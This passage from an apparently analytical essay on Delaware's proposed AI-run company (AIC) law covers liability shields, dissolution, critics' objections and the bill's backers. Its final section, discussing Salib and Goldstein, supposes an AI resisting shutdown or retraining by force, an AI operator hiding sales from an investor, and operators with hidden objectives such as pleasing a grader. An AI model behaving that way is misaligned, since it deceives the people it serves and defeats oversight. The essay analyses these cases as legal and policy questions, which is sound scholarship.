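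These presumptions do not extend to the member, which is liable for fraud only if it "used the AIC to engage in fraud or any willful violation of law" (§ 81-303(d)). The definition of a wilful violation includes conduct that the violator should have known was illegal, so a careless founder may still be liable. But if the operator hid card sales because of an objective nobody had detected, the investor might win against the company but have no claim against its owner beyond any missing capital.

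### Shutting the company down

The Secretary of State's office can suspend a test immediately and order the AIC dissolved if the office has reasonable grounds to suspect illegal conduct, activity outside the approved purpose, or harm to the state's interests (§ 8009(e)). It can act before a violation occurs if one seems imminent. A creditor can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that lacks capital or breaks the law (§ 81-601(a)(4)). The court may choose a milder remedy.

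Closing the company could hurt an investor who depends on future sales. Suppose it closes after ten months, when she has received 60 of her 150. Its machines sell for 60, and it has 20 in the bank and no other creditors. If her contract gives her only a share of sales, the member could try to keep the 80 by arguing that she has no claim because there will be no more sales. If the contract makes the remaining 90 due on dissolution, she can claim as a creditor and should receive most of the 80 after the state takes its tax.

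She should therefore insist on that clause before investing. Without it, a request for dissolution might hurt her more than it hurt the founder, who would know she was unlikely to make one.

### Does Delaware need a new kind of company?

In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026), Norm Ai's chief executive, John Nay, and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, argue that a ban on AI-run businesses would fail, and that a legal form gives courts "a defined target" for responsibility and damages. If the United States offers no suitable home, they expect these businesses to move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

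The argument for having a legal entity to sue is sound, since a court can do little about an anonymous wallet. The argument about moving offshore is weaker, because the sandbox requires capital, sworn statements and open records. A founder who wants to avoid the courts would not apply, whatever Delaware offers.

Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, said in WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this", given how many companies form there. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, said in effect that Delaware has no overall plan for the harm such companies could cause. He also pointed out that nobody knows which businesses the committee would admit. A trial can answer some questions that lawmakers can't settle in advance, but Bruner's objection is reasonable while basic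 matters such as the minimum capital remain undecided.

David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the proposal "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Software can already run an ordinary LLC, so the new form has to offer something more. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive to join would be the chance to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. The main addition for owners seems to be § 81-303(c). Someone who sets an AI agent to work might otherwise be liable for its acts under the law of agency, and this provision removes that liability if the AIC was adequately capitalized at the time.

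Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects the bill to create "an overly generous liability shield" that nobody has properly justified, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Comer fears the bill could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from the consequences of reckless acts. State Representative Frank Burns told Delaware Public Media that the shield would encourage companies to use riskier models.

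Suppose, to illustrate Burns's point, that a careful model earns its owner 20, while a riskier one earns 30 but has a 10% chance of causing 200 in damage. An owner who must pay for all the damage would earn 10 on average from the riskier model, so he chooses the careful one. If he can lose only the 50 he put into the company, he would earn 25 on average from the riskier model, so he chooses that one.

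The duty to add capital could reverse his choice again. Once the victims had a claim for 200, the company's liabilities would exceed its assets, and its owner would have to make up the difference. Whether the shield is too generous therefore depends largely on how courts would read §§ 81-402 and 81-403 and on whether the owner has any money. Baker and Burns are probably right that it is too generous if courts read the duty narrowly, but if the duty is as broad as it looks, a lender could be better protected in an AIC than in an ordinary LLC.

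Fasken raises the possibility of requiring insurance or a guarantee from the parent company. Either would protect creditors if the owner runs out of money, which matters because the owner may be a shell company.

Critics also question the motives behind the bill. Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of entity would greatly benefit the state's revenues, and under the draft she would chair the committee and set the minimum capital. The direct gain would be small, at least at first. Even 10,000 AICs would pay only $10 million in annual tax, about 0.5% of the more than $2 billion that Delaware collects from companies.

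Norm Ai has a more direct interest, because it sells the kind of compliance checks that the committee might require. Delaware paid the company $10,000 for consulting in September. In WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware's lack of transparency*, the firm of the private lawyer who drafted the bill says that practising lawyers have always helped write the state's company law and that legislators make the decisions. That is a fair answer about the drafter, but it doesn't cover a supplier helping to shape the rules for its own market. The committee could reduce that problem by stating what a check must achieve and accepting any product that achieves it.

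### Whether an AI can have something to lose

Critics also object to any law of this kind because they doubt that a lawsuit can deter an AI manager. As Xu argued, the penalties that restrain people have little effect on an AI agent.

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law could give AI systems something to lose. They imagine an advanced AI whose goals conflict with people's. People could switch it off or retrain it, and it could use force to stop them. Each side has a reason to attack first, although both would be better off at peace, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

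Salib and Goldstein would let such systems make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. People and AI systems could then trade repeatedly, and an attack by either side would end the gains from future trade. The AI would only need a goal that money or computing power could advance, and wouldn't have to be kind or share human values.

Delaware's draft gives these rights to the company, not the AI. The member owns whatever remains after the debts are paid and can replace the manager or change its abilities. If the investor wins a judgment for 40, the AI manager loses nothing of its own. It might still avoid a lawsuit if it is instructed to protect the company's balance, but the law can rely only on deterring the member.

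Suppose a different law let the vending operator own the bond of 50 and keep 1 a month for itself. If it expects to run the business for another 40 months, its future income is worth 40. With a 50% chance of proof, cheating would cost it an average of 45, half the combined value of the bond and future income, which is more than the 40 it could gain by hiding sales. But if the provider will retire the model in ten months, the future income is worth only 10, and cheating would cost an average of 30, less than the operator could gain.

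Salib and Goldstein's approach therefore works best for an AI that expects to last, or that values what its successor could do with the money. It is also unclear who would own the money when thousands of companies run copies of the same model. A copy managing one company might not change its conduct to protect the savings of another.

Property would not motivate an operator with certain hidden objectives. An operator trained to please a grader would be deterred by losing its savings only if money helped it please the grader. Even when property does motivate the operator, it creates a risk, because an operator with a harmful objective could spend its savings on that objective. The investor could ask that the savings stay locked until she had received her full 150. Until then, they would serve as part of the bond, and the operator could not use them against her.
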